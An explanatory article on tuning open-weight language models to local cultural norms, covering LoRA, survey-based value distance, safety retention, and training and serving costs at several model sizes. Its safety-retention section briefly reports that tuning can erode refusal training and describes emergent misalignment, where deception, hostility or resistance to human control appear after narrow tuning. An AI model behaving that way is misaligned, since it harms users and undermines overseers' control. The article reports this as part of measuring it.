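# Model size and the tuning of open language models to local norms

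## What is being tuned, and how success is measured

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. An open-weight model is one that its developer has published so that others can download it, run it and train it further. Governments, companies and community groups now tune open-weight models to local norms, meaning the values, customs and expectations of a country or community. *Aligning AI with Culture*, in Communications of the ACM, reports their complaint that the widely used models lean towards the languages and cultures of the United States and Europe. Masakhane, a research network with more than 1,000 participants from 30 African countries, works with the open models Llama and DeepSeek. The Brazilian company Maritaca AI uses open-source tools to build models for Portuguese speakers. India's government-backed BharatGen chose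 the more expensive option of training a small model from scratch, with a quarter of the training data in Indian languages.

Suppose a ministry wants an assistant for its public website that answers as the country's citizens would expect. It can choose from three open-weight models, with 4, 11 and 70 billion parameters (4B, 11B and 70B). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The ministry needs to know how much tuning each model would cost, how much the tuning would change its answers, and how much of the safe behaviour that the developer trained into it would remain. All three may depend on size, and the best model on one measure may not be the best on the others.

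Models exist at all three sizes: Qwen3-4B from the Chinese company Alibaba, Bielik-11B from the Polish consortium SpeakLeash, and Llama 3.1 70B from Meta. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tuned the first two to survey answers. Differences between the three may not come from size, because their makers also used different data and training methods. Comparing sizes within a model family, a set of models that one developer builds in nearly the same way, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) point out in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that Google trained the 2B and 9B Gemma models to imitate a stronger model, but trained the 27B model in the ordinary way.

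### Parameters and stages of training

A model's parameters are arranged in large grids of numbers called matrices. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies that list by one matrix after another to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters so that these probabilities fit the training text better.

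An ordinary model uses nearly all its parameters to process each token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model holds many parallel blocks of parameters and sends each token through only a few. Its total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those used for any one token. *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on Sri Lankan values, including Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose name gives its 235B total and 22B active parameters. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count roughly determines how much computation each token takes. Because the two counts can differ by a factor of ten, giving only one as the model's "size" can mislead.

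Developers train language models in two phases. In the long first phase, pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. This produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably follow instructions. All later training is called post-training, and it usually combines several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, trainers supply example prompts with the answers they want and adjust the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers and a judgement of which is better. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A ministry that tunes a downloaded model adds another round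 of post-training and can use any of these methods.

Earlier rounds of training have already changed the model. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) followed Llama 3.1 70B from the base model through the supervised, preference and reinforcement stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe. At each stage the model answered survey questions in the role of real respondents from twelve countries. The base model's answers varied more than the respondents' did, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) 1.22 times as large. After supervised fine-tuning the ratio was 0.59, and the two later stages barely changed it. The prompt may account for part of the drop, because the base model has no chat format and received the questions as plain text to continue. The ministry would start from a model whose range of opinion somebody else has already narrowed.

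### The LoRA update

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter in the model. Most of the local tuning that researchers have published uses something lighter: low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Take a matrix W with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning learns a separate change for each of its d × k entries. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

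W + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often between 4 and 64. Training adjusts only B and A, which together hold r × (d + k) numbers. B starts as all zeros, so the tuned model is identical to the original at the first step. After training, the tuner can permanently add BA to W, and the model then runs as fast as before.

GPT-3, the 175B model that Hu and colleagues used as their largest test, shows the saving most clearly. One of its attention matrices is 12,288 by 12,288, about 151 million entries. At rank 4, B and A together have 98,304. Tuning two matrices this way in each of GPT-3's 96 layers means training about 19 million numbers, about 0.01 per cent of the model. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The remaining 350 gigabytes is essentially the frozen model, which has to stay in memory however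 few numbers the tuner trains.

Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a trained model to a new task takes only a simple change, one that a low-rank matrix can express with few numbers. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two sufficed. But their tasks included summarising chats and turning questions into database queries, and the results do not show that such a small change can make a model reflect a country's opinions.

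For a square matrix of width d tuned at rank r, the trained share is 2r/d, so at a fixed rank it shrinks as the matrices get wider, which they do in larger models. Using rank 16 on both a 4B and a 70B model therefore trains a smaller share of the 70B model, which complicates comparisons between them.

### Four meanings of local alignment

A ministry that asks for a "locally aligned" model could mean one that speaks the language well, or one that knows the customs, such as what to bring to a funeral. It could also mean a model that reproduces the population's spread of opinion, so that if 30 per cent of citizens reject a statement, about 30 per cent of the model's answers do too. Or it could mean a model that follows local norms in conversation, for instance when a user asks whether to defy their parents over a marriage. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues,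 2026) divides the research literature along much the same lines.

A model can gain on one of these and lose on another. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) applied four methods to a 12B Gemma model, each meant to make it answer alike in every language. That is desirable for general facts, but the right answer to "What is the emergency number?" depends on the country. With one method, accuracy on general-knowledge questions in six languages rose by 1.9 points, while accuracy on questions about local daily life fell by 3.4. All four methods reduced accuracy on the local questions to some extent. Han and colleagues had removed the country names from these questions, so part of the loss may come from the model failing to infer the country from the language, even though it still has the local knowledge.

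Fluency in a language does not guarantee that a model reflects local opinion either. Rystrøm and colleagues asked models, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, to imagine ten random people's views on a topic, and compared the share in favour with survey results. Better command of a language went with a closer match to the surveys among the Gemma models, but not among OpenAI's models outside English. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found that English prompts brought models closer to Mexican and Chilean norms for showing emotion than Spanish prompts did.

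The gap between opinion and conduct is perhaps the most awkward for a ministry, because surveys are the cheapest training data it can get. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained a separate LoRA for each of ten cultures on answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They then tested whether the tuned models could judge which messages were offensive by each culture's norms. The average score for the chat version of the 8B Llama 3.1 fell from 30.0 to 28.0 out of 100, and the model tuned on a given culture was often not the best at judging that culture's norms. The base version improved from 23.8 to 27.2, but it also produced fewer unusable answers, so it may have learned mostly to follow the format.

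People show the same gap. Yao and colleagues had more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore fill in a values questionnaire and then rank the values at stake in concrete situations. A participant's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values that person would rank higher about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A language model matched the two sets of value labels, which adds noise and may lower the figure, but the link is still a very weak basis for a tuning programme.

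### Value distance

The spread of opinion is the easiest of the four meanings to measure, because surveys already record it. The usual reference is the World Values Survey, whose seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. *WorldValuesBench* (2024) counts 94,728 participants in 64 countries or territories and 290 questions. *ACE-Align* (2026) lists 44 of the questions under social values, norms and stereotypes, 23 under ethics and 12 under religion. In one question, respondents rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. Czolgowski and Iyasele report mean ratings of 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States.

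To get a comparable spread of answers from a model, researchers tell it to answer as a persona, which is a demographic profile such as a Slovak woman aged 30 to 49 with secondary schooling. They ask the question many times and count the answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked it 100 times for each of 63 personas.

Then they need a number for how far apart the two spreads lie. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) adopted the 1-Wasserstein distance for this, and much later work has followed. One can picture the answers as piles of earth standing on the options. The distance is the least work, in earth moved times steps carried, that turns the model's piles into the people's. When the options have an order there is a simple formula. Let F(k) be the share of answers at option k or below. For a question with K options,

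distance = |F_people(1) − F_model(1)| + … + |F_people(K−1) − F_model(K−1)|

The largest possible result is K − 1, which occurs when all the people choose one end of the scale and all the model's answers are at the other. Dividing the result by K − 1 gives the value distance, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1.

Take a question with four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree":

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
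|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| People, cumulative | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Model, cumulative | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Gap | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 100 points, or 1.0. Dividing by three gives a value distance of 0.33. In this case, the unnormalised figure of 1.0 means that the model's average answer is one full option away from the people's.

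The reason for choosing this measure is that it accounts for the order of the answer options. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports it alongside the Jensen-Shannon distance, which treats the options as unrelated labels. Moving a tenth of the answers from "strongly agree" to an option nobody had chosen changes the Jensen-Shannon distance by the same amount whether that option is "agree" or "strongly disagree".

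Value distance has a weakness too, because it can favor a model that reproduces no disagreement. In the same example, a model that always picks option 2 has a value distance of 0.27, better than the 0.33 of the model in the table. Ziaei therefore reports the ratio of standard deviations separately. On that ratio, the model in the table would score a perfect 1 and the one-answer model 0.

This happened when Ziaei tuned the preference-trained 70B model on survey answers. The unnormalised distance improved from 0.69 to 0.55, but the spread shrank from 0.64 of the human figure to 0.50. For Nigeria the spread was 0.11 of the human figure. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, because a rule that always gives each country's most common answer would have matched 63.2 per cent of respondents, more than any model in the study. Tuning can also shrink the differences between countries. In *Aligned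 but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) tuned six models of 4B to 9B on survey data from 14 countries. Agreement with the survey rose in all six. They also scored how differently the models answered as people from different countries, a measure on which real respondents score 37.9. The models scored between 17 and 32 before tuning and below 11 afterwards.

### What surveys leave out

Some of the trouble comes from asking a model survey questions at all. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that direct questions often draw neutral or safety-minded answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined three assumptions behind survey-based tests: that the result reflects the model and not the test's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts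 can reliably make a model take a culture's view. They found serious limitations in the approach. The survey data also doesn't cover every country. Poland is missing from the seventh wave, so Czolgowski and Iyasele had to use Slovakia instead when they tested the Polish model.

Surveys also do not record how a model behaves in open conversation. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that matching local survey answers more closely does not imply appropriate behaviour in longer text or dialogue. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tried to measure behaviour directly by putting ten personal dilemmas to three commercial models for users from ten countries. On a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers overall, and 1.85 points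 more for Nigeria. For Japan, the advice was more collectivist than local survey answers. The direction of these differences is more believable than their exact size, because the study compares, for example, advice about an arranged marriage with a country's average view of divorce, and the two language models that scored the advice agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58).

A national average also hides disagreement within the country. In the four Asian societies that Yao and colleagues studied, demographic groups within one culture differed by 0.306 on their measure of values, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Participants also gave different answers when asked what they personally thought was right and what they believed their community expected. A ministry that wants a model to answer "as citizens would expect" wants something closer to these community expectations, while most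 items in the World Values Survey record personal views. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that models were better at judging norms than at matching people's personal choices.

Tuning a model to local norms also raises the question of whether it should follow the majority. Muthugala and colleagues had to settle this in practice. They surveyed 205 people online about 51 candidate Sri Lankan values, kept the 40 that more than half endorsed, and used them to generate about 150,000 training examples, each explaining how a situation supports its value. A value that 55 per cent of respondents hold enters the training data in the same form as one that nearly everyone holds. The researchers defend the low threshold by arguing that a stricter one would discard values that are widely held but vary by region, religion or ethnic group. That is a fair reason to include those values, but it leaves open how the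 model should treat people who disagree. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which also measures models against surveys, expressly takes no stance on whether models should match the survey results. The ministry cannot settle that question with a distance measure, and *Communications of the ACM* reports that communities already argue over who should govern such models and what should go into them.

### Safety retention

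Chat models are released with training meant to keep them from doing harm, and further tuning can weaken its effect even when nobody intends it to. Safety retention is how much of the original safe behaviour remains after tuning. If a model refused 95 of 100 harmful requests before tuning and 76 after, its retention on that test is 80 per cent.

Refusal tests are the most common kind. The tester gives the model the same harmful requests before and after tuning and counts the refusals. A careful tester adds harmless requests that sound dangerous, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Truthfulness tests use questions about common misconceptions and measure how often the model repeats them. Tests of broad misalignment check for deception, hostility or resistance to human control in situations unrelated to the tuning data. They became necessary after researchers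 discovered emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

These tests can misjudge locally tuned models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a broad test covering 37 behaviours, uses English scenarios that the paper describes as reflecting mostly Western assumptions. A model tuned to show more deference to elders or officials might lose marks for doing what the ministry asked, and a model that refuses properly in English might not do so in its users' language.

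The meaning of a low refusal rate after tuning also depends on the kind of model that was tuned. Muthugala and colleagues tuned base models, which have had little or no safety training, whereas Zhang and colleagues tuned chat models, which have had it. In a chat model, a low rate means that tuning damaged the safety training, but a base model may simply never have been taught to refuse.

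## What tuning costs at different sizes

A larger model costs the ministry more to tune and to serve, which means running the finished model for the public. Each training run needs more computation and memory, and getting the settings right takes repeated runs. A survey of citizens, a team of annotators, translation and a local test set cost the same for a 4B model as for a 70B one.

Suppose the ministry has 150,000 training examples of about 200 tokens each and trains on them once, for a total of about 30 million tokens. It is considering models with 4B, 8B and 70B parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which has 671B total parameters and 37B active ones.

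### Computation

Training uses each parameter three times for every token. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming number on the way to a prediction. In the backward pass, it starts from the error in that prediction and does two more multiplications, one to carry the error back to earlier layers and one to work out how the parameter itself should change. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments that the American AI company published in September 2025, counts these steps for a square matrix N numbers wide. Each takes N² multiply-adds, so the total is 3N². A multiply-add is two operations, which gives the usual rule of thumb:

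operations for full tuning ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

LoRA freezes the matrix, so nobody needs to know how its entries should change, and the third step drops out. The two thin matrices add 6NR multiply-adds, where R is the rank, for a total of 2N² + 6NR. With a matrix 4,096 wide and rank 16, the addition is about 1 per cent. Hence:

operations for LoRA ≈ 4 × parameters × tokens

LoRA therefore saves only a third of the computation, although it trains less than 1 per cent as many parameters, because training still has to pass the error back through the whole frozen model to reach the small matrices. Both formulas leave out the computation that compares tokens with one another in the attention layers, which matters for long documents but hardly for examples of 200 tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formulas use the number of active parameters.

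### Memory

Full tuning with Adam, the usual optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes), commonly takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Two hold the parameter, two hold the change computed from the latest examples, four hold a more exact copy of the parameter, and eight hold two running averages that Adam uses. A frozen model takes 2 bytes per parameter, or half a byte if the tuner rounds each parameter to 4 bits. Rounding doesn't reduce computation, because the chip unpacks the numbers before multiplying. A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its parameters, since any token might use any of the blocks.

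The 16-byte figure depends on the set-up. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA took 350 gigabytes on the 175B GPT-3, or 2 bytes per parameter. Full tuning took 1.2 terabytes, which is about 7 bytes per parameter rather than 16, probably because they stored the optimiser's numbers at lower precision. Every set-up also needs working memory for the examples being processed, and this grows with their length and with how many the chip handles at once.

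### Thirty million tokens on four models

The Nvidia H100, a common chip for this work, has 80 gigabytes of memory and a rated speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Real training runs reach only part of that speed. The figures below assume 40 per cent, or about 400 trillion operations a second, which takes a well-arranged run. They also assume a price of $2.74 an hour. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that level for an index of completed rentals on 16 October 2026. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives almost the same asking price, $2.73, for the rental firm Massed Compute. The median advertised rate across 34 providers was $3.53, and a ministry that paid it would need to add 29 per cent to every price here.

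| | 4B | 8B | 70B | 671B (37B active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, full tuning (× 10¹⁸) | 0.72 | 1.44 | 12.6 | 6.66 |
| Operations, LoRA (× 10¹⁸) | 0.48 | 0.96 | 8.4 | 4.44 |
| H100-hours, full tuning | 0.5 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| H100-hours, LoRA | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Price, full tuning | $1.37 | $2.74 | $24 | $13 |
| Price, LoRA | $0.91 | $1.83 | $16 | $8.45 |
| Memory, full tuning | 64 GB | 128 GB | 1,120 GB | 10,736 GB |
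| Memory, frozen at 16 bits | 8 GB | 16 GB | 140 GB | 1,342 GB |
| Memory, frozen at 4 bits | 2 GB | 4 GB | 35 GB | 336 GB |

The mixture needs about half the computation of the 70B model but nearly ten times the memory. Its low price in the table is misleading. Full tuning would fill at least 135 H100s, which could in theory finish the run in two minutes. But loading the model, testing the set-up and finding faults take much longer, and the ministry pays $370 an hour for the chips during that time. Spreading a model over so many chips also slows each of them down, because they wait for data from one another. If utilisation on the mixture fell to 20 per cent, it would no longer be cheaper to tune than the 70B model.

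LoRA cuts operations by a third at both 4B and 70B, but it makes the most practical difference at 70B. Full tuning at that size takes at least 14 H100s, whereas LoRA on a 4-bit copy fits on one, leaving 45 gigabytes for working memory. The ministry then no longer needs a cluster or the engineers to run it. At 4B, full tuning already fits on a single chip, though only just, so LoRA helps less.

### Reported runs

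Czolgowski and Iyasele report that, on one Nvidia A100 GPU, tuning Qwen3-4B on 1,003 examples took 4.9 minutes and tuning Bielik-11B on 1,180 examples took 13.6 minutes. Both runs made three passes through the data. At the $1.38 an hour that Mills lists for an A100, the runs cost 11 and 31 cents.

Time per example rose from 0.29 to 0.69 seconds, a factor of 2.4, while the parameter count rose by a factor of 2.75. The increases are close enough to proportional to support the formula, though a comparison of only two models from different makers is a weak test. Fixed overheads or differences in example length could explain why the two factors differ.

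For absolute training time, the assumption of 40 per cent utilisation looks optimistic. If each example was 150 tokens long, which is a guess from the format (a short profile and one survey question), the 11B run used about 9 per cent of the A100's rated speed. Small batches of short examples leave much of a chip idle, and unpacking 4-bit parameters takes time. A ministry that copied this set-up could expect to pay four or five times the LoRA prices in the table, which is still under ten dollars for the 4B and 8B models. The memory rule's estimates are also too low. Half a byte per parameter gives 2 gigabytes for the 4B model and 5.5 for the 11B, but Czolgowski and Iyasele report 6 to 8 for each. The difference is presumably due to working memory and parts of the model that stay at higher precision.

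Testing took longer than tuning. The first round of testing put 18,900 survey questions to three models and used 48.6 minutes of A100 time, while the two tuning runs together used 18.5 minutes. Each answer was a single number. A test of open conversation generates far more text per question, and a larger model needs more compute for each token.

A team usually needs more than one run to get the result it wants. Testing five learning rates (how far each step moves the parameters) on three data mixtures, twice each to see how much chance matters, takes 30 runs. With LoRA, the 30 runs cost $27 at 4B and $480 at 70B. A team can save money by choosing the data mixture on a small model and running only the last few trials on the large one, although the best mixture at 4B may not be the best at 70B.

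### When LoRA matches full tuning

The saving from LoRA is worthwhile only if the resulting model is as good as a fully tuned one. Thinking Machines Lab tested this on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate for each setup. Earlier comparisons may have been unfair to one method or the other because they skipped that search. On data sets for instruction following and reasoning, LoRA learned as much per example as full tuning and reached the same final loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token) when two conditions held.

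One condition is that the tuner applies LoRA to all the layers, especially the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. Applying it only to the attention layers gave clearly worse results, and the number of trained parameters doesn't explain the gap. On the 8B Llama model, attention-only LoRA at rank 256 trained 0.25 billion parameters and did worse than feed-forward-only LoRA at rank 128, which trained 0.24 billion. Hu and colleagues had recommended adapting the attention layers alone, and much later work followed them, including that of Czolgowski and Iyasele, who adapted just two attention matrices per layer. Their results may therefore understate what LoRA can do at 4B and 11B.

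The other condition is that the data must not exceed what the added matrices can store. When it does, learning slows down, and this happens sooner at low ranks. Thinking Machines Lab offers a rough way to check. A text data set contains around one bit of information per token, and earlier research found that networks can store about two bits per parameter. The ministry's 30 million tokens would then hold at most 30 million bits. On the 8B Llama model, rank 16 across all layers gives about 44 million trainable parameters, enough to store 88 million bits. Rank 1 gives about 3 million parameters and 6 million bits, too few to memorise the data, though learning its general patterns should take less. The company says that how to measure this capacity is an open question, so the check is useful mainly for spotting a rank that is far too low.

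At a fixed rank, the adapter matrices grow with the model, so data that fits at 70B may exceed their capacity at 4B. If a comparison uses the same rank at every size, a shortage of adapter capacity could look like a limit of the small model itself. Raising the rank on the small model removes the problem and takes almost no extra computing resources.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full tuning, and in a sweep over 14 Llama and Qwen models that factor did not depend on the model's width. A team that changes model size can therefore reuse much of what it learned about settings. But LoRA coped less well with large batches in some tests, and raising the rank did not help. Tuners use large batches to keep many chips busy, so on a big cluster the saving could be smaller than a third.

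Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, has published *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of instructions for reproducing the result. The evidence is indirect for local norms because the experiments measured loss on instructions and reasoning. Two models with equal loss might still differ in value distance or in how often they refuse harmful requests.

Le Bellier, in *Affinage efficace des paramètres pour l’adaptation des grands modèles de langues*, uses two even lighter methods to adapt models to everyday cultural knowledge. Prompt-tuning freezes the whole model and trains only a short run of artificial tokens placed before the user's text. Prefix-tuning does something similar at every layer. A team that needs one version per culture can then store a single model and a small file for each culture. Both methods save storage and optimiser memory, but they need about as much computation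 as LoRA because the error still has to pass back through the full model.

### Preference tuning and reinforcement learning

The prices so far are for supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation compares the model being tuned with a frozen copy of the original. With LoRA, running that copy adds about 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 4, and the second answer in each pair doubles the number of tokens. A preference pair therefore costs about three times as much as a supervised example of the same length, or $48 for the ministry's 150,000 examples at 70B. LoRA needs little extra memory for this, because switching off the added matrices turns the tuned model back into the original. Full tuning changes the original weights, so it needs either a second copy in memory or a separate pass beforehand to record the original's probabilities.

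Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to generate its own training text. In one mathematics experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used about 10,000 problems and sampled 32 answers to each, or 320,000 answers in total. Suppose each answer is 500 tokens long and the model has 70B parameters. Training on those 160 million tokens with LoRA takes 31 H100-hours, or $85. Based on *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* by Ornn, a firm that tracks chip rents, a 70B model on an H100 generates a million tokens for between $0.26, when the chip is fully busy, and $0.68, in more ordinary use. Generating the answers therefore adds $42 to $109, which brings the total to roughly ten times the price of the supervised run.

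Answer length affects this cost more than anything else. The company's experiments on harder problems allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens, and generating 320,000 answers of that length with a 70B model would cost between $2,000 and $3,200. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, used 5.3 million answers, about 17 times as many. Math answers can be checked against an answer key, but the ministry would need people or a second model to score replies about family duty or religious custom. If the second model were as large as the one it grades, scoring could add a good part of the generation cost.

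LoRA suits reinforcement learning particularly well. Thinking Machines Lab found that even rank-1 LoRA matched full tuning, and attributes this to how little the model learns from each answer. A single score per answer carries about one bit, so the mathematics experiment supplied about 320,000 bits, far fewer than the 3 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter on the 8B model. The argument would not hold for training that drew more information from each answer than a single score.

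### The price of local data

Muthugala and colleagues tuned models of 4B, 8B and 9B parameters to Sri Lankan values. Preparing the data would have taken as much work if they had tuned only one model. Their survey of Sri Lankan values ran for 30 days in three languages. Three annotators labelled and judged samples of the training data, and Sri Lankan students checked the 1,000 questions in the test set. The team automated most of the work. A commercial language model sorted news reports and rewrote them as training examples, and Google Translate translated these into Sinhala, with a fixed glossary for the value terms.

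As a rough estimate, three annotators who each spend three minutes on each of 1,000 test questions would work 150 hours. At an assumed $10 an hour, that costs $1,500, as much as 94 LoRA runs on the 70B model. Having people write 10,000 training examples at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours and cost $17,000. Wages differ greatly between countries, but even at $2 an hour the writing alone would cost over $3,000, six times as much as all 30 runs at 70B. For supervised tuning on this amount of data, computation is therefore a minor cost at any of these sizes, and the ministry gains little by choosing a small model to save on training.

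Generating training data with a language model costs less than hiring human annotators, but the data may be worse. Le Bellier notes that annotators are scarce for less-resourced cultures, so data sets for them are either small or generated by language models, which can introduce unchecked stereotypes. A ministry that uses generated data to save money may end up tuning its model to match how another model portrays the country.

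Computation costs more than data when the number of tokens grows a thousandfold. This can happen if the ministry wants to teach a model a language it handles poorly by continuing its pre-training on raw text, which is cheap to collect. Model size then matters a great deal for the training budget. Full tuning on 30 billion tokens costs $24,000 per run for the 70B model and $1,370 for the 4B model. According to Thinking Machines Lab, LoRA is a poor substitute for full tuning at this scale because so much text exceeds what the added matrices can store.

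### Serving

Once the model is public, the ministry has to keep it in chip memory day and night. The table gives the smallest number of H100s that can hold each model at 16 bits and what they cost for a year at $2.74 an hour.

| | One LoRA run | 30 LoRA runs | H100s to serve | A year's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | $0.91 | $27 | 1 | $24,000 |
| 8B | $1.83 | $55 | 1 | $24,000 |
| 70B | $16 | $480 | 2 | $48,000 |
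| 671B (37B active) | $8.45 | $250 | 17 | $408,000 |

The two chips that serve the 70B model cost as much in three hours as its LoRA run did. After 12 days they have cost more than the $1,500 test set, and after five months more than the test set and the hand-written examples together. The small models can also run on cheaper chips, which the table doesn't show. Mills lists Nvidia's L40S, which has 48 gigabytes of memory, at $0.97 an hour, or about $8,500 a year. Storing the parameters at 4 bits helps the larger models more, because the 70B then fits on one H100 and the mixture on five. This may reduce quality, which the ministry would have to test in its own language.

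Whether the ministry needs its own chips depends on traffic. A million answers a month, at 300 tokens each, come to 3.6 billion tokens a year. At Ornn's ordinary-use figure of $0.68 per million tokens, a 70B model could generate these for about $2,450. The ministry's two H100s would be idle about 95 per cent of the time, but it would still pay the $48,000. With dedicated chips and modest traffic, the model's total parameters determine the serving bill. If the ministry shares chips, it pays only for the work done, so local data can cost more than several years of serving.

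LoRA makes it easier to share a server. Thinking Machines Lab points out that one server can hold a single copy of a base model along with many sets of added matrices, and switch between sets from one request to the next. At rank 16 on the 8B Llama model, a set takes under 90 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model. Several ministries or language communities in one country could share a server this way, provided they agreed on a base model. Splitting the rent would save them more if the model were larger.

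The number of active parameters is a good guide to the operations needed to train a model, but not a reliable guide to the price of serving a token. A mixture does little computation per token, yet in Ornn's figures for shared chips it is much cheaper than a dense model on only one of two chips. On the A100, a sparse 120B model with 5.1B active parameters costs $0.29 per million tokens in ordinary use, and a dense 70B model costs $0.75. On the H100, they cost $0.64 and $0.68, although the dense model uses nearly 14 times as many parameters per token. The software may explain as much as the models do, because the sparse model's measurements on the two chips come from different serving set-ups, and Ornn estimated the dense model's A100 figure.

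### Falling prices

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of using AI to reach a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Estimates vary with the test and the level of performance, and earlier ones cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

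Chip rents, by contrast, have risen. The A100's spot price rose 20 per cent between March and September 2026, according to Ornn, while the share of listed A100s in use went from 74 to 90 per cent. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that in November rents rose another 4.4 per cent for the A100 and 6.7 per cent for the H100, even as the average price of paid model use fell by 39 per cent. Chip-hours make up most of the cost of tuning a model of a given size, so that cost has not fallen along with the price of using AI and may well have gone up.

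A given level of ability has become cheaper, partly because smaller models can do what larger ones used to do, and partly because of better serving software and competition between sellers. Epoch AI's figures do not separate these causes. To the extent that smaller models explain the drop, a ministry that needs a 70B model today may find a later 8B model good enough, and could then serve it on one cheap chip. Prices fall more slowly for abilities that models have had for some time. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, and small models may catch up more slowly on the customs of a small country, about which there is much less text to learn from.

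This favours spending on the survey, the training examples and the local test set, which carry over to the next model, whatever its size. A LoRA adapter fits only the model it was trained on, so the ministry will have to tune again whenever it changes models, which costs a few dollars to a few hundred. A long lease on enough chips for a 70B model does not suit a ministry that may want a much smaller model in two years.

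## What theory predicts about size and ease of change

A larger model takes more compute to tune per example, but work on intrinsic dimension and on scaling laws for fine-tuning suggests that it needs fewer examples, or a smaller change to its parameters, to reach the same result. Work on elasticity suggests that larger models also lose trained behaviour more quickly. Researchers tested these ideas on paraphrases, translation, school mathematics and film reviews, so applying them to local norms is an extrapolation.

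### Intrinsic dimension

Full tuning can adjust each of a model's parameters independently. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many independent adjustments a task really needs. They trained only a short list of d numbers and used a fixed random rule to spread them over the whole model:

θ = θ₀ + P(v)

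Here θ₀ stands for the original parameters, v for the d trained numbers, and P for the rule that turns v into a change to every parameter. If d is 200, for example, each of the 200 numbers adjusts all of the model's hundreds of millions of parameters at once, in proportions set at random. The team repeated the training with different values of d. The smallest d that reached 90 per cent of the fully tuned model's score is the task's intrinsic dimension for that model. If full tuning gave 85 per cent accuracy, the target was 76.5 per cent.

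Tuning RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing required adjusting only 207 numbers, while the smaller RoBERTa-Base required 896. The older BERT models required 1,037 for the large version and 1,608 for the small one. Across more than a dozen models from eight families, those with more parameters tended to need fewer numbers adjusted.

Those models differed in more than size. Aghajanyan and colleagues say that the best experiment would pre-train one design at many sizes, which they could not afford. They did retrain RoBERTa-Base and found that its intrinsic dimension kept falling as pre-training went on, with the size unchanged. If the larger models in the comparison also had more or better pre-training, that would explain part of the trend. The 90 per cent target is lenient too. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing already scores 50,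 so a rise to 76.5 is only about three-quarters of the gain from 50 to 85. (The term has a second meaning. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for the dimension of a model's internal representations, which peaked at about 19 to 22 in all six models tested, whatever their width.)

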